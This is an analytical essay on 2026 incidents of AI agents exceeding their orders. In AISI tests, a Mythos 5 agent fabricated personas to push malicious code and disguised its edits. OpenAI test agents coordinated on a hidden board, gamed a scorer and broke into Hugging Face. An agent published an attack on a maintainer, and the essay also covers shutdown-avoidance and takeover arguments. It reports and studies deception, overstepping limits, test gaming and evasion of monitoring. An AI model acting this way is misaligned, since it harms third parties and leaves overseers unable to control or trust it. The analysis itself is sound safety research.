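The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has far better records. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a cyber security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, on a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took actions on the live internet that went beyond the test, 19 in total.

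Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's human maintainer into approving the code. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also sent harmful files to real people. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

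AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. They then searched the records of all 122 runs with software and by hand, so there is little doubt about what the agents did. But the technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people. An agent that mistook a maintainer for a character in an exercise would not have been knowingly deceiving a real person, though the maintainer was real either way.

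The rate of nine runs in 43, about 21 per cent, isn't a good estimate of how often Mythos 5 behaves this way. One agent left accounts and messages that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent. AISI also made conditions unusually permissive by allowing internet access and switching off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Over several days in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well agents can attack software. Each agent had to use one specified weakness in a program to reach a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant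 to keep them fully isolated from one another. Some agents had impossible tasks because the specified weakness didn't allow an attack, which the test's developers didn't know.

Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks. One of them set up a message board, which roughly 1,200 agents eventually used to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, though OpenAI had not asked the agents to do any of these things.

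Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, so they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI never included that check, and the simple cheat would have worked from the start.

This mistaken belief helps explain the attack. Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, reports that the agents concluded Hugging Face would have the solution to their test. Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' messages and written reasoning, found that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that some agents joined to find solutions to their own tasks,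 or to get shared infrastructure and login credentials.

The attack was therefore several steps away from the order. An agent needed a legitimate-looking flag to pass the test, so it sought clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. Each aim served the one before it, as Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" do, though his program's aims were confined to checkers.

The investigators came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of individual runs. They had to hand much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information, though the investigators say every important removal was mentioned. The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the records, but only in small, easily noticed trials. A model's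 written reasoning isn't always a true account of why it acts. The messages are better evidence of motive because the agents used them to divide up the work.

### Forty-four incidents and no rate

Three cases can't show whether such behaviour is common. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. METR took 18 from its own evaluations, 24 from public documents and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. It believes most of the public cases happened during real use. The list excludes tests that researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour.

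METR scores each case on overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and deception, which is what it did to avoid detection. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within the task, and the highest covers agents that resisted an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. Claude Opus 4.7 then scores each case within its tier, for example by judging how hard it would have been for a person to do the same thing. Seven of the cases involve Opus 4.7 itself, so scores from an independent grader would be more convincing.

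Of the 44 cases, 25 involve both overreach and deception. In 5, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even if the user had checked more closely. No agent managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its records, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case.

The catalogue can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many runs the cases came from. If the 44 cases were the full total from 10,000 runs, the rate would be 0.44 per cent. If they were the full total from 100 million, it would be less than one in two million. But the 44 are only a selection. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations and kept only those that looked most interesting, and it says that companies may have had much worse incidents that they missed or didn't report. The catalogue can't be used to rank developers either. Anthropic's published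 reports on its models supplied 21 of the cases, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more.

For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched public sources for incidents, because behaviour in tests may not occur in ordinary use. But such a search can find only what somebody noticed and wrote about.

### Initiative, hidden aims or human error

People made many of the mistakes behind these incidents. AISI hadn't told its agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond the intended task to solve the challenge. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scientific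 American's *AI agents went rogue again* that "you ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of rogue agents hides the decisions people made.

Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators suspected the developers of a publicity stunt. AISI sells no models, so it had little reason to take part in one.

Mitchell is right about the conditions, but human error and initiative can both be part of the explanation. An employee who finds the office door jammed and climbs in through a neighbour's window still chose the window. The impossible tasks explain why OpenAI's agents needed another way to pass, and the poor monitoring explains why nobody stopped them sooner, but these failures don't explain why the agents set up a message board and divided the work between hundreds of agents. In some of AISI's runs, the agents went beyond the test even though they had all the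 instructions they needed to solve it properly.

In all three cases, a person gave the order and the agent came up with a plan to carry it out, so the agents showed initiative in choosing the means. AISI also concluded that the agent acted as it did to complete its task.

The attack on Hugging Face comes close to initiative in projects. Whoever launched the test would certainly have needed an explanation of the attack, and a single agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. But the order specified only one program and one weakness, and didn't let the agents decide what to undertake.

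There is some evidence that the agents had aims of their own. OpenAI asked them to attack a program in a specified way, but many of them instead pursued a pass mark by any means. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing automatic checks, which could leave a model inclined to pass checks whether or not it has done what people wanted. If so, nobody asked for that aim, just as nobody asked the coffee shop's agent to fund wild coffee plants. But the pass mark looks more like a distorted version of the assigned goal than a new one, since a pupil who cheats in an exam is still trying to pass it.

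Some agents deliberately ended their runs and submitted their work early so that other agents could learn how the scorer reacted. They risked failing their own tasks, and nobody had asked them to help the others, which makes this the hardest behaviour to explain as following an order. However, some of them believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing a flag, in which case they had little to lose. Copies of one model may also treat similar tasks as a single shared task.

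Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by telling the agents that nobody will score the test, or that they will get full marks for reporting that a task is impossible. They could then see whether the agents still cheat and break into systems when it gains them nothing.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Tuquero that such an attack is essentially the same as a chess program beating him, because in both cases a program is pursuing its objectives. His comparison fits the evidence on where the aims came from, but it is not very reassuring because a chess program can only move chess pieces.

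### Subgoals that suit many different goals

An agent that pursues only the goal it was given may still seek power. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). They pointed out that very different goals often call for the same subgoals. An agent told to make a profit for the coffee shop and one told to protect wild coffee plants would both do better with more money and computing power. Both would do worse if somebody switched them off or gave them a different goal. An agent may therefore try to avoid being switched off, even if it feels no fear, because it has worked out that it couldn't finish the job afterwards.

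A small calculation shows why this might hold for goals that nobody has specified. Suppose an agent can produce result A now, or first acquire a machine that can produce B, C or D. If each of the four results is equally likely to suit its goal best, the agent should acquire the machine in three cases out of four. If the machine could produce *n* results, the share would be *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 99 per cent when *n* is 99. Money, computers and access to other people's systems are like the machine, because an agent can use each of them to produce many different results.

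The calculation assumes that every goal is equally likely, the machine costs nothing and the agent always makes the best choice. None of this is true of a real agent. Developers don't pick goals at random, and many tasks, such as ordering milk, are too small for an agent to gain anything by taking control of the supplier. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the argument and found that agents with random desires would tend to keep their options open and preserve their desires. He didn't find a general tendency towards the other subgoals on Bostrom's list, and thought the results gave weak support at best to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

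The summer's incidents partly fit the argument. Some of OpenAI's agents joined the attack to get credentials and infrastructure, and one of AISI's agents collected accounts that others could reuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* lists unauthorised resource acquisition among the behaviours observed in the 2026 incidents, and places them at level 2 on a warning scale from 0 to 4. But AISI's agents didn't try to break out of the sealed environment they ran in or attack AISI's own systems.

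These are also poor tests of a claim meant to hold for nearly any goal, because the assigned goal was to break into computers, and people who do that want credentials. An agent that collected credentials during an unrelated task, such as planning a menu, would be stronger evidence.

### What each catastrophe would need

Several routes to catastrophe don't require an agent to have any aim of its own. The table sorts some common scenarios by the least initiative each would need.

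| Scenario | Who supplies the aim | Least initiative needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terrorists order agents to shut down a country's hospitals | The terrorists | None, though initiative in means would make the attack more dangerous |
| Agents with a harmless order damage essential systems while looking for a way to carry it out | An ordinary user or company | In means |
| An agent with a large, lasting order gathers resources and stops people from switching it off | The company that gave the order | In means |
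| An agent told to "grow this business" starts an undertaking that harms people on a huge scale | The owner | In projects |
| A model whose training left it with an aim nobody intended takes control from people to achieve it | No person | In ends |

If machines do only what people tell them, that rules out only the last scenario. It makes the terrorist scenario worse, because the machines would follow terrorists' instructions too. Axios reports that Michael Dalton, an OpenAI researcher, expects attackers to soon deliberately use groups of agents organised the way OpenAI's agents organised themselves. Mitchell also considers people who equip agents to do harm the more immediate danger.

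The scenarios in which an agent takes initiative only in how it pursues a goal differ from these cases partly in scale. The agents already find routes that no one intended, but the stakes in a fitness class or a software test are far lower than in a catastrophe. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would need access to something that many lives depend on, and people would have to be unable to notice or stop it in time. AISI warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

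Better instructions wouldn't remove an unintended aim that came from training. A company can withdraw a badly worded instruction, but to remove such an aim it would have to find it and train the model again.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal view in Planned Obsolescence, where she called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot. Globaia's *Real-world incident record* quotes her as saying that it feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover that begins with the AI company itself. It is hard to know what "halfway" means here. The agents had gone far in organising themselves and getting around controls, but their goal was to pass a test. A takeover would need an aim that lasts beyond a test, and much better concealment. Cotra notes that these agents weren't trying hard to be sneaky. She worries that a later group would be, and that people might then get no clear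 warning.

### Can engineers remove the problem?

Sceptics can reply that all these cases were faults in specification, in which people gave the agent an unclear or impossible task, left it a way to do harm and weren't watching. These faults can be fixed. AISI is tightening its control of internet access, monitoring tests as they run and checking that agents can solve the tasks in the intended way. Graham Barlow, a technology journalist quoted by The Next Web, now ends every order to an agent by telling it to do only what an ordinary user could do and to ask before doing anything irreversible. Better tools and checklists also helped Claudius's shop.

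These measures will probably prevent many incidents, but unclear instructions can't explain them all. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks. Such an agent recognises the limit but treats it as less important than passing, so it may also disregard another sentence in the prompt.

Blocking one communication route at a time may not work either. Axios reported that OpenAI's staff wiped an earlier message board without knowing it existed, and that the agents found another way to communicate within two days.

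Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that companies have enormous financial incentives to stop their models from behaving like this and still can't do it. But companies also have a financial incentive to make agents persistent, because customers pay for agents that keep trying when something goes wrong. Developers may find it hard to train an agent to persist with a difficult bug but stop when it reaches a waiting list.

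The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether specific training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether a developer's planned remedies would address the cause. If the cause is mostly impossible tasks and missing rules, giving agents solvable tasks and clear rules should stop the behaviour. If training has taught agents to care more about passing than about having permission, they may follow the rules only when they expect someone to check.

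## Reports of agents that started ventures unasked

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, but the stories people most often tell as proof that a machine can start something itself seem to involve no instructions at all. In these stories, all from 2026, one agent forms a company, another looks for a job, a third attacks a man who rejected its work, and a forum of agents invents a religion. In each case, somebody had set up the agents and usually given them a character to play, but it is much harder to find out whether anybody asked for what they did.

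### Manfred's company

In spring 2026 a project called ClawBank announced that its agent Manfred had formed its own company in Ohio without direct instruction. *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account* (Griffin, 2026) repeats the claim that no agent had done this autonomously before. ClawBank's developer, Justice Conder, said that Manfred had "autonomously initiated and completed" the process. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* qualified its report with "purportedly".

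BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) reports that Manfred filled in the online form for an Employer Identification Number, which the US tax authority uses to identify a business, and had the number within seconds. The agent also opened an insured bank account in the company's name and set up a wallet for more than 30 digital assets, with plans to start trading cryptocurrency by the end of May. Today's agents can do this kind of paperwork, so it is believable that Manfred "completed" the process, but the claim that it "initiated" the process needs better evidence.

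The agent's character is one reason for doubt. It calls itself Manfred Macx, after the hero of Charles Stross's science fiction novel *Accelerando* (2005), who sets up large numbers of companies run by software, so an agent playing Macx is staying in character when it forms a company. Its profile picture shows Max Headroom, a 1980s television presenter who was billed as computer-generated but was played by an actor in make-up.

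The platform is another reason, because ClawBank builds tools that let agents form companies and hold money, and Manfred did what its makers had equipped it to do. A similar service requires little from a person. In Meow's *Form Your LLC in Claude*, a founder asks Claude to form a company, then proves their identity with a social security number, a driving licence and a selfie. Claude files the papers and applies for the tax number without further prompting. Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* adds that US banking law still requires the legal account holder to be a person or a verified business.

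Accounts of who signed for Manfred's company conflict. BlockEden.xyz says that no human signed the founding documents, while the blog Rentier Digital says, without giving a source, that Conder signed as legal guarantor and would be liable for the company's debts. The second account is more plausible because the tax form requires a "responsible party", who must be a human with a taxpayer number unless the applicant is a government body. The company's tax number proves only that somebody completed the form, and anyone who applies online gets one just as quickly.

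Ohio publishes company filings, so the founding document should show who signed it. To show who had the idea, ClawBank would have to publish everything Manfred read before it filed, including its description of itself and any messages from Conder. If that text contains a line such as "form a company", ClawBank has little incentive to publish it, because the current story is excellent advertising for its product.

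### Pip looks for work

In September 2026 Henry Shevlin, who studies AI at the University of Cambridge, received an email from an agent called Pip asking for paid work. Pip had been running for 12 days. According to the Romanian news site A1.ro, it offered portraits and other images, quick web searches and voice-overs, and wrote that its resources would last another two and a half months at its initial rate of use. Shevlin published the email, and it spread quickly.

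Pip runs on iLands, a platform from the company PawLogic. PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026) explains that agents there pay for their own reasoning, messages and tool use with tokens, which serve as a kind of currency. An agent that runs out goes dormant but keeps its memories and possessions, and it can start again if it receives more tokens.

This is enough to make an agent look for jobs without being told to. Suppose an agent has 75,000 tokens and uses 1,000 a day. It has 75 days left, which is about what Pip reported. If a typical job takes 2,000 tokens and earns 12,000, each job adds 10,000 tokens, or ten days. If an email takes 50 tokens to write, sending one is worthwhile as long as more than one in 200 leads to a job. Staying active is the sort of all-purpose subgoal that Omohundro and Bostrom described.

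Such an agent would also send a great many emails, because the calculation doesn't include the recipient's time. Jeff Sebo, a professor at New York University, says he received 40 similar messages in one week. The founder of iLands has since said the platform may limit how often its agents write and stop them from contacting the same person repeatedly. When many agents on one platform have the same idea, it more likely came from the platform than from any of the agents.

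PawLogic calls scarcity "a natural constraint rather than a forced script". That's fair in that rent doesn't dictate how a tenant earns a living. But PawLogic charged the rent, built iLands as a place where agents work for people and are paid for it, and gave them email. Within that set-up, Pip still had to choose what to sell and whom to ask. Its choice of Shevlin was sensible and easy to explain. Fast Company reports that another agent had written to him in February, that he posted about it, and that more agents wrote to him after seeing the post. Anyone searching the web for a person who takes emails from AI agents seriously would soon have found him.

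The platform says that no human wrote or programmed Pip's email, but the email itself can't confirm this. flyingpenguin's *Cambridge Philosopher Says Anthropic Sent Russell’s Teapot to His Inbox* objected that the only evidence of an AI sender for the February message was the email's own statement, and the same objection applies to Pip. Other people have also received emails from agents, which makes it less likely that Pip was simply a hoax. Jay's *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me* reprints a pitch from another iLands agent, Razzlo, which had read his comment on a programmers' forum and offered him a 20-dollar report on his competitors. The pitch is accurate and specific, and software could easily have produced it, but Razzlo's owner could have told it to find customers on that forum. Danjou's *An AI Agent Emailed Me* describes a similar case off the platform, in which the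 agent readily named the person who operated it.

According to iLands, Pip earned 70 dollars within 48 hours and had another 56 dollars on the way. One client paid 20 dollars for a page on Pip's website, and another paid 50 for an account of what it is like to be an AI agent. The work came after the story had spread, so these clients probably hired Pip because it was famous. The figures also come from PawLogic itself, which had opened iLands to the public only in July and was looking for users.

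According to PawLogic's launch announcement, another agent spent most of its earnings during the trial period on studying architecture and making architectural drawings, earned almost nothing from them and went dormant. The token budget can't explain this, since the agent was spending what kept it running. If nobody had suggested architecture to it, this would be closer to choosing its own goals than anything Pip did. But the user may have described the agent as an architecture enthusiast when setting it up, which would explain all of it, and the announcement doesn't include the user's description. PawLogic's complete logs, from the user's first words to the email or the last drawing, would settle the question for both agents.

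### An attack on a volunteer

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026), Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. The post, which the AI Incident Database quotes, accused Shambaugh of insecurity and of trying to "protect his little fiefdom". Shambaugh had closed the request under the project's rule that a human must be involved in new code. He had also set the task aside for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to do it himself.

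Shambaugh has investigated the case more thoroughly than anyone else. At first, he could not tell whether a person had prompted the attack. The agent's owner then wrote to him anonymously, and Shambaugh published the statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, along with the file that described the agent's personality.

The owner had given MJ Rathbun a standing instruction to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The owner had also told it to set its own timers for checking messages and finding new projects, and to blog often about its work. The owner's messages were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment, the owner usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and says their only response to the bad reception was to tell the agent to act more professionally.

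The statement is sloppy, though. One sentence reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests that a "not" is missing.

MJ Rathbun's personality file told the agent that it was a "scientific programming God", that it should have strong opinions and not let humans or AI bully or intimidate it, and that it shouldn't be an asshole. An agent that reads this before every session and then has its code rejected for being an AI could quite easily write an angry blog post. But the file also invited the agent to edit it, and the owner doesn't know when the line "Don't stand down" was added, so the agent may have written part of the instructions it followed.

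Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75 per cent. He gives 20 per cent to the owner having ordered or approved the attack, and 5 per cent to a human posing as an agent. As evidence that the agent acted without direction, he notes that the code request, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and that the agent produced long posts faster than a person could have. The owner's prose is also quite unlike the agent's, including in the shape of the apostrophes.

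These are good reasons to think that software wrote the post, but weaker evidence that nobody asked for it, because the owner could have typed "write something about this guy" in a few seconds. The owner could send messages at any time during the 59 hours, waited six days after the attack to come forward, and is still anonymous. However, the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which makes it less likely that the owner wanted to cause trouble.

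If the owner is telling the truth, the attack was the agent's own project by the earlier rule of thumb, because the owner needed an explanation for it. The owner wrote "I do not know why MJ Rathbun decided" to publish it. The attack did not clearly serve a new goal, however. The agent was already trying to get its code accepted, and it had orders to reply and to blog. Shaming the man who had refused the code served all three purposes, though it was a very poor way to get the code accepted.

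The record that would have settled the matter is probably gone. Slashdot reports that the owner deleted the virtual machine and the server, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable". The companies whose models MJ Rathbun used might still have some of its requests, but the owner had switched between several companies so that no single one would see everything.

Second-hand accounts of the case are a poor substitute for first-hand ones. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that Ars Technica withdrew its story because an AI had made up the quotations attributed to Shambaugh.

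### Who was posting on Moltbook

MJ Rathbun's owner said the agent had spent some time on Moltbook, a forum meant only for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Within days its agents seemed to be discussing their own consciousness, publishing manifestos against humanity and worshipping crustaceans in a religion called Crustafarianism. But the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, an average of 88 each, and people could post directly under an agent's name.

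In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to try to separate the agents' own posts from those that people had prompted. Most Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at regular intervals, in this case at least four hours apart, to look at the forum and perhaps post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post regularly and that a person would interrupt the rhythm. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap.

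For example, an account with gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 6 hours has an average gap of 4.5 hours, a standard deviation of about 0.87 and a coefficient of variation of 0.19. Another with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 16 hours has the same average but a coefficient of about 1.48. Li classed accounts with coefficients below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as under human influence.

| Class | Coefficient | Accounts | Share |
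| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous | Below 0.5 | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| Unclear | 0.5 to 1 | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | Above 1 | 5,387 | 54.8% |

These are shares of the 9,838 accounts that had posted at least five times. The other 82 per cent of accounts had posted too little to classify. The 54 per cent figure is the share of accounts with irregular timing, though Shambaugh cites it as the study's estimate of how much of Moltbook's activity came from humans masquerading as bots.

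Irregular timing can have other causes. An agent that wakes every four hours and writes three posts in a row has gaps of roughly 0, 0 and 4 hours, which gives a coefficient of about 1.4 with no human involved. An agent that wakes on time but posts only when it finds something worth answering will also look less regular. If it posts on a random half of its wakings, its coefficient is about 0.71, which puts it in the unclear class. The method therefore tends to penalise agents that exercise some choice about when to post.

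Regular timing doesn't prove independence either, since a spammer can post a fixed message on a timer. Li's autonomous accounts posted a median of 11.3 times a day, or about once every two hours. That is hard to reconcile with an agent that wakes at most once every four hours and posts at even intervals, so some of the accounts may have been simple scripts.

Li checked the method mainly against a shutdown of Moltbook. The site went offline for about 44 hours after Wiz's discovery, and when it returned, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall, and Li takes this to mean that agents under human control came back first. But Li also reports that the autonomous share rose to 47.9 per cent in the days after the restart, and attributes this to timer-driven agents needing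 no reconnection and coming back before the humans did. These explanations contradict each other. Li also had no set of posts whose origin was known, so the classification's accuracy is unknown.

The study is more persuasive about the stories that made Moltbook famous. Li looked for the first account to post on each of six themes and compared how common each theme was before and after the shutdown.

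| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall after the shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents' consciousness | Irregular | 2.5 times |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9 times |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5 times |
| Manifestos against humanity | Unclear | 7.2 times |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.9 times |
| A secret language | Not classified | 1.6 times |

None of the six themes began with an account that Li classed as autonomous. Moltbook's instructions explain the talk of "my human", which many readers found touching or sinister. They suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". The declines in frequency are less informative than they look, because all six themes became rarer, including "my human", and interest in a new website usually fades.

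Other studies of Moltbook are more cautious about who wrote the content. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that some of it may come from humans imitating agents. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found an account that posted 6,384 times in 15 days, about once every three and a half minutes. No person types at that rate for two weeks, but a person may well have decided what the account should promote.

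*When Agents Talk* (2026) stresses a form of steering that no timing method could detect. Owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, manner and topics. These files vary in how much freedom they leave the agent. An agent whose owner has described it as a prophet may preach every four hours without further prompting. To trace Crustafarianism to its source, researchers would need the founding agent's files and the owner's messages from before 29 January, when the first post appeared.

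### How much one case can prove

One genuine case would be enough to show that an agent can start something unasked. The trial in which seven agents chose their own businesses comes close to showing this for projects, and its records are public. The Manfred and Pip stories would add something only if their agents had started without even a broad order to earn money or form companies, and both stories have the least evidence on that point.

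Like METR's catalogue of incidents, these stories can't show how often this happens, however many there are, and some of these may also be staged. If one agent in 100,000 does something startling without a prompt, and another one in 100,000 has an owner who stages such an act, then 1.5 million agents would produce 15 genuine cases and 15 staged ones. A reader of a single story couldn't tell which kind it was.

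Even an honest recipient's testimony is weak evidence that an agent acted unasked, because the message doesn't show whether someone prompted the agent to send it. In December 2025, agents in the AI Village sent unsolicited emails to strangers. Willison reproduces one in which GPT-5.2 thanked The Carpentries, a group that teaches computing skills to researchers, and added that no reply was needed. It must have looked at least as spontaneous as Pip's. But the Village's published logs show that the organisers had told the agents to perform random acts of kindness.

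## Whether AI stays an adviser: predictions and records of use

Pip and MJ Rathbun made the news because agents seldom behave that way, or at least are seldom noticed doing it. AI companies have begun to publish records of ordinary use, which are a better guide to how much freedom agents normally have. These records also help settle a debate that predates today's agents, about whether advanced AI would act in the world or only advise people, as a decision support system does.

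### The case for a tool

The best-known case for AI as an adviser is Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, who then co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of AI. He criticized its researchers for assuming that an advanced AI would be an agent with some overriding goal.

His counterexample was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings, print the route or ignore it, and the program gains nothing by tricking anybody. He described the difference between a tool and an agent in two steps:

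1. Both calculate which action would do most to increase some quantity, such as profit, from the data they have.
2. The tool then explains the result to a person, including the likely side effects and the other good options. The agent carries out the action.

He argued that programmers can leave out the execution as long as they can separate these steps. He thought they could do this with nearly all modern software, and that a very capable tool would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent. One objection was that a tool must act to gather data. He replied that it can work from the data it has and recommend what else to collect. Another was that somebody would launch an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals, which he said called for security measures against such people.

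The trouble with this proposal is that if a tool and an agent differ by only one instruction, anyone who has the tool can add that instruction and turn it into an agent. Something like this happened when developers connected language models to mailboxes and payment accounts.

A tool might even recommend that its owner let it act as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* imagines asking a tool for the best plan its owner can afford, and points out that the AI is itself one of the owner's resources and may be quicker and cheaper than anyone the owner could hire. The best plan may then be to let the AI do the job, and an honest tool would report this. The owner can still refuse, and a tool that accounts for the risks might rank the plan lower.

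Karnofsky's distinction also covers only who acts, not who chooses the projects. Even if the coffee shop's owner approves every plan the tool prints, the tool is still choosing the projects.

### Why tools might become agents

The writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gave two reasons to expect people to prefer agents, one of them economic. People who ask for directions want to reach a destination, and would happily let a machine drive them there. Requiring a person to approve each step also slows the work, and the delay matters more as the machine gets faster.

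Suppose the coffee shop's agent needs 50 minutes to prepare an offer and the owner needs 10 minutes to check it. Removing the owner would save 10 of the 60 minutes, or about 17 per cent. If a new model prepares the offer in 5 minutes, the whole job takes 15, and removing the owner would save about 67 per cent. The owner's check now looks like the main delay, although it takes no longer than before.

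Human checking can lose its value as well. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose between moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

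The other reason is that agents may learn better. A system that can choose its own experiments needn't waste effort on questions it has already answered, just as researchers who can stop a trial once the result is clear often need fewer patients. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can match any tool, because it can always choose to only answer questions, and can beat the tool whenever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to know when not to act.

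That assumption leaves out a lot. Qwen sent strangers 50 false invoices when it could have declined. The argument about learning also uses "action" very broadly, to include a network selecting which part of a picture to focus on and a training program selecting which examples to study. Those choices may well make a system more intelligent, but none of them requires giving it control of something like a bank account. Absolute Zero chose its own practice problems, and people could still use the resulting model solely for advice.

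The economic argument is stronger. Gwern expects people to prefer agents to tools unless the agents are considerably worse, but accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents.

A more recent version, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, is on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares' book. It agrees that companies build agents because customers want them, and adds that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, even if its engineers want a docile tool. Its evidence includes OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to repair a faulty test. This is a good example of an AI taking initiative in how it does a task, but somebody had given o1 the test.

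AI might also act a great deal without ever becoming one agent in charge of everything. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to treating advanced AI as a single mind with a goal and described it as a collection of services that perform tasks. One service might build the coffee shop's website and another might pay its suppliers, while no program runs the shop. The difficulty is much the same as with tools, because an owner who wants less work can put an agent in charge of the services.

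### A scientist that explains but does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to develop deep learning, and his co-authors proposed a different adviser in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would form theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, but would not act. They want researchers to use it to speed up science, to check what AI agents propose to do, and to help build more intelligent systems, a task they think is particularly dangerous to give to agents.

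Bengio and his co-authors think agency might emerge during training even in a system without the execution step. They would therefore train the system on a fixed objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world, so that it has nothing to gain from changing the world.

For safety, they would also restrict some questions to counterfactual ones, about what would happen if nobody saw the answer. Suppose customers ask an AI whether the shop's roaster will go out of business. If the AI says yes and they take their orders elsewhere, the forecast may come true as a result. A system rewarded for accuracy could learn to favour such forecasts.

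Someone could still build an agent around the scientist. For example, they could repeatedly ask it which of ten actions would raise profit most and send each answer to a payment account. The proposal therefore depends on controlling who can connect the system and what they can connect it to.

Checking other agents' actions is a more promising use commercially, because it would let companies keep their agents. But the checker needs a limit on the risk of each action, and small risks add up. If it allows any action with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm, an agent could take 10,000 allowed actions a day, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance, and cause one serious harm a day on average.

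### How much freedom users give

Records of use can show whether people are already handing over control to AI, though they can't settle what AI will eventually become. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used two sources of data. The company could follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent. It also sampled 998,481 single actions by agents that customers had built on its models, but could not reliably link those actions into sessions.

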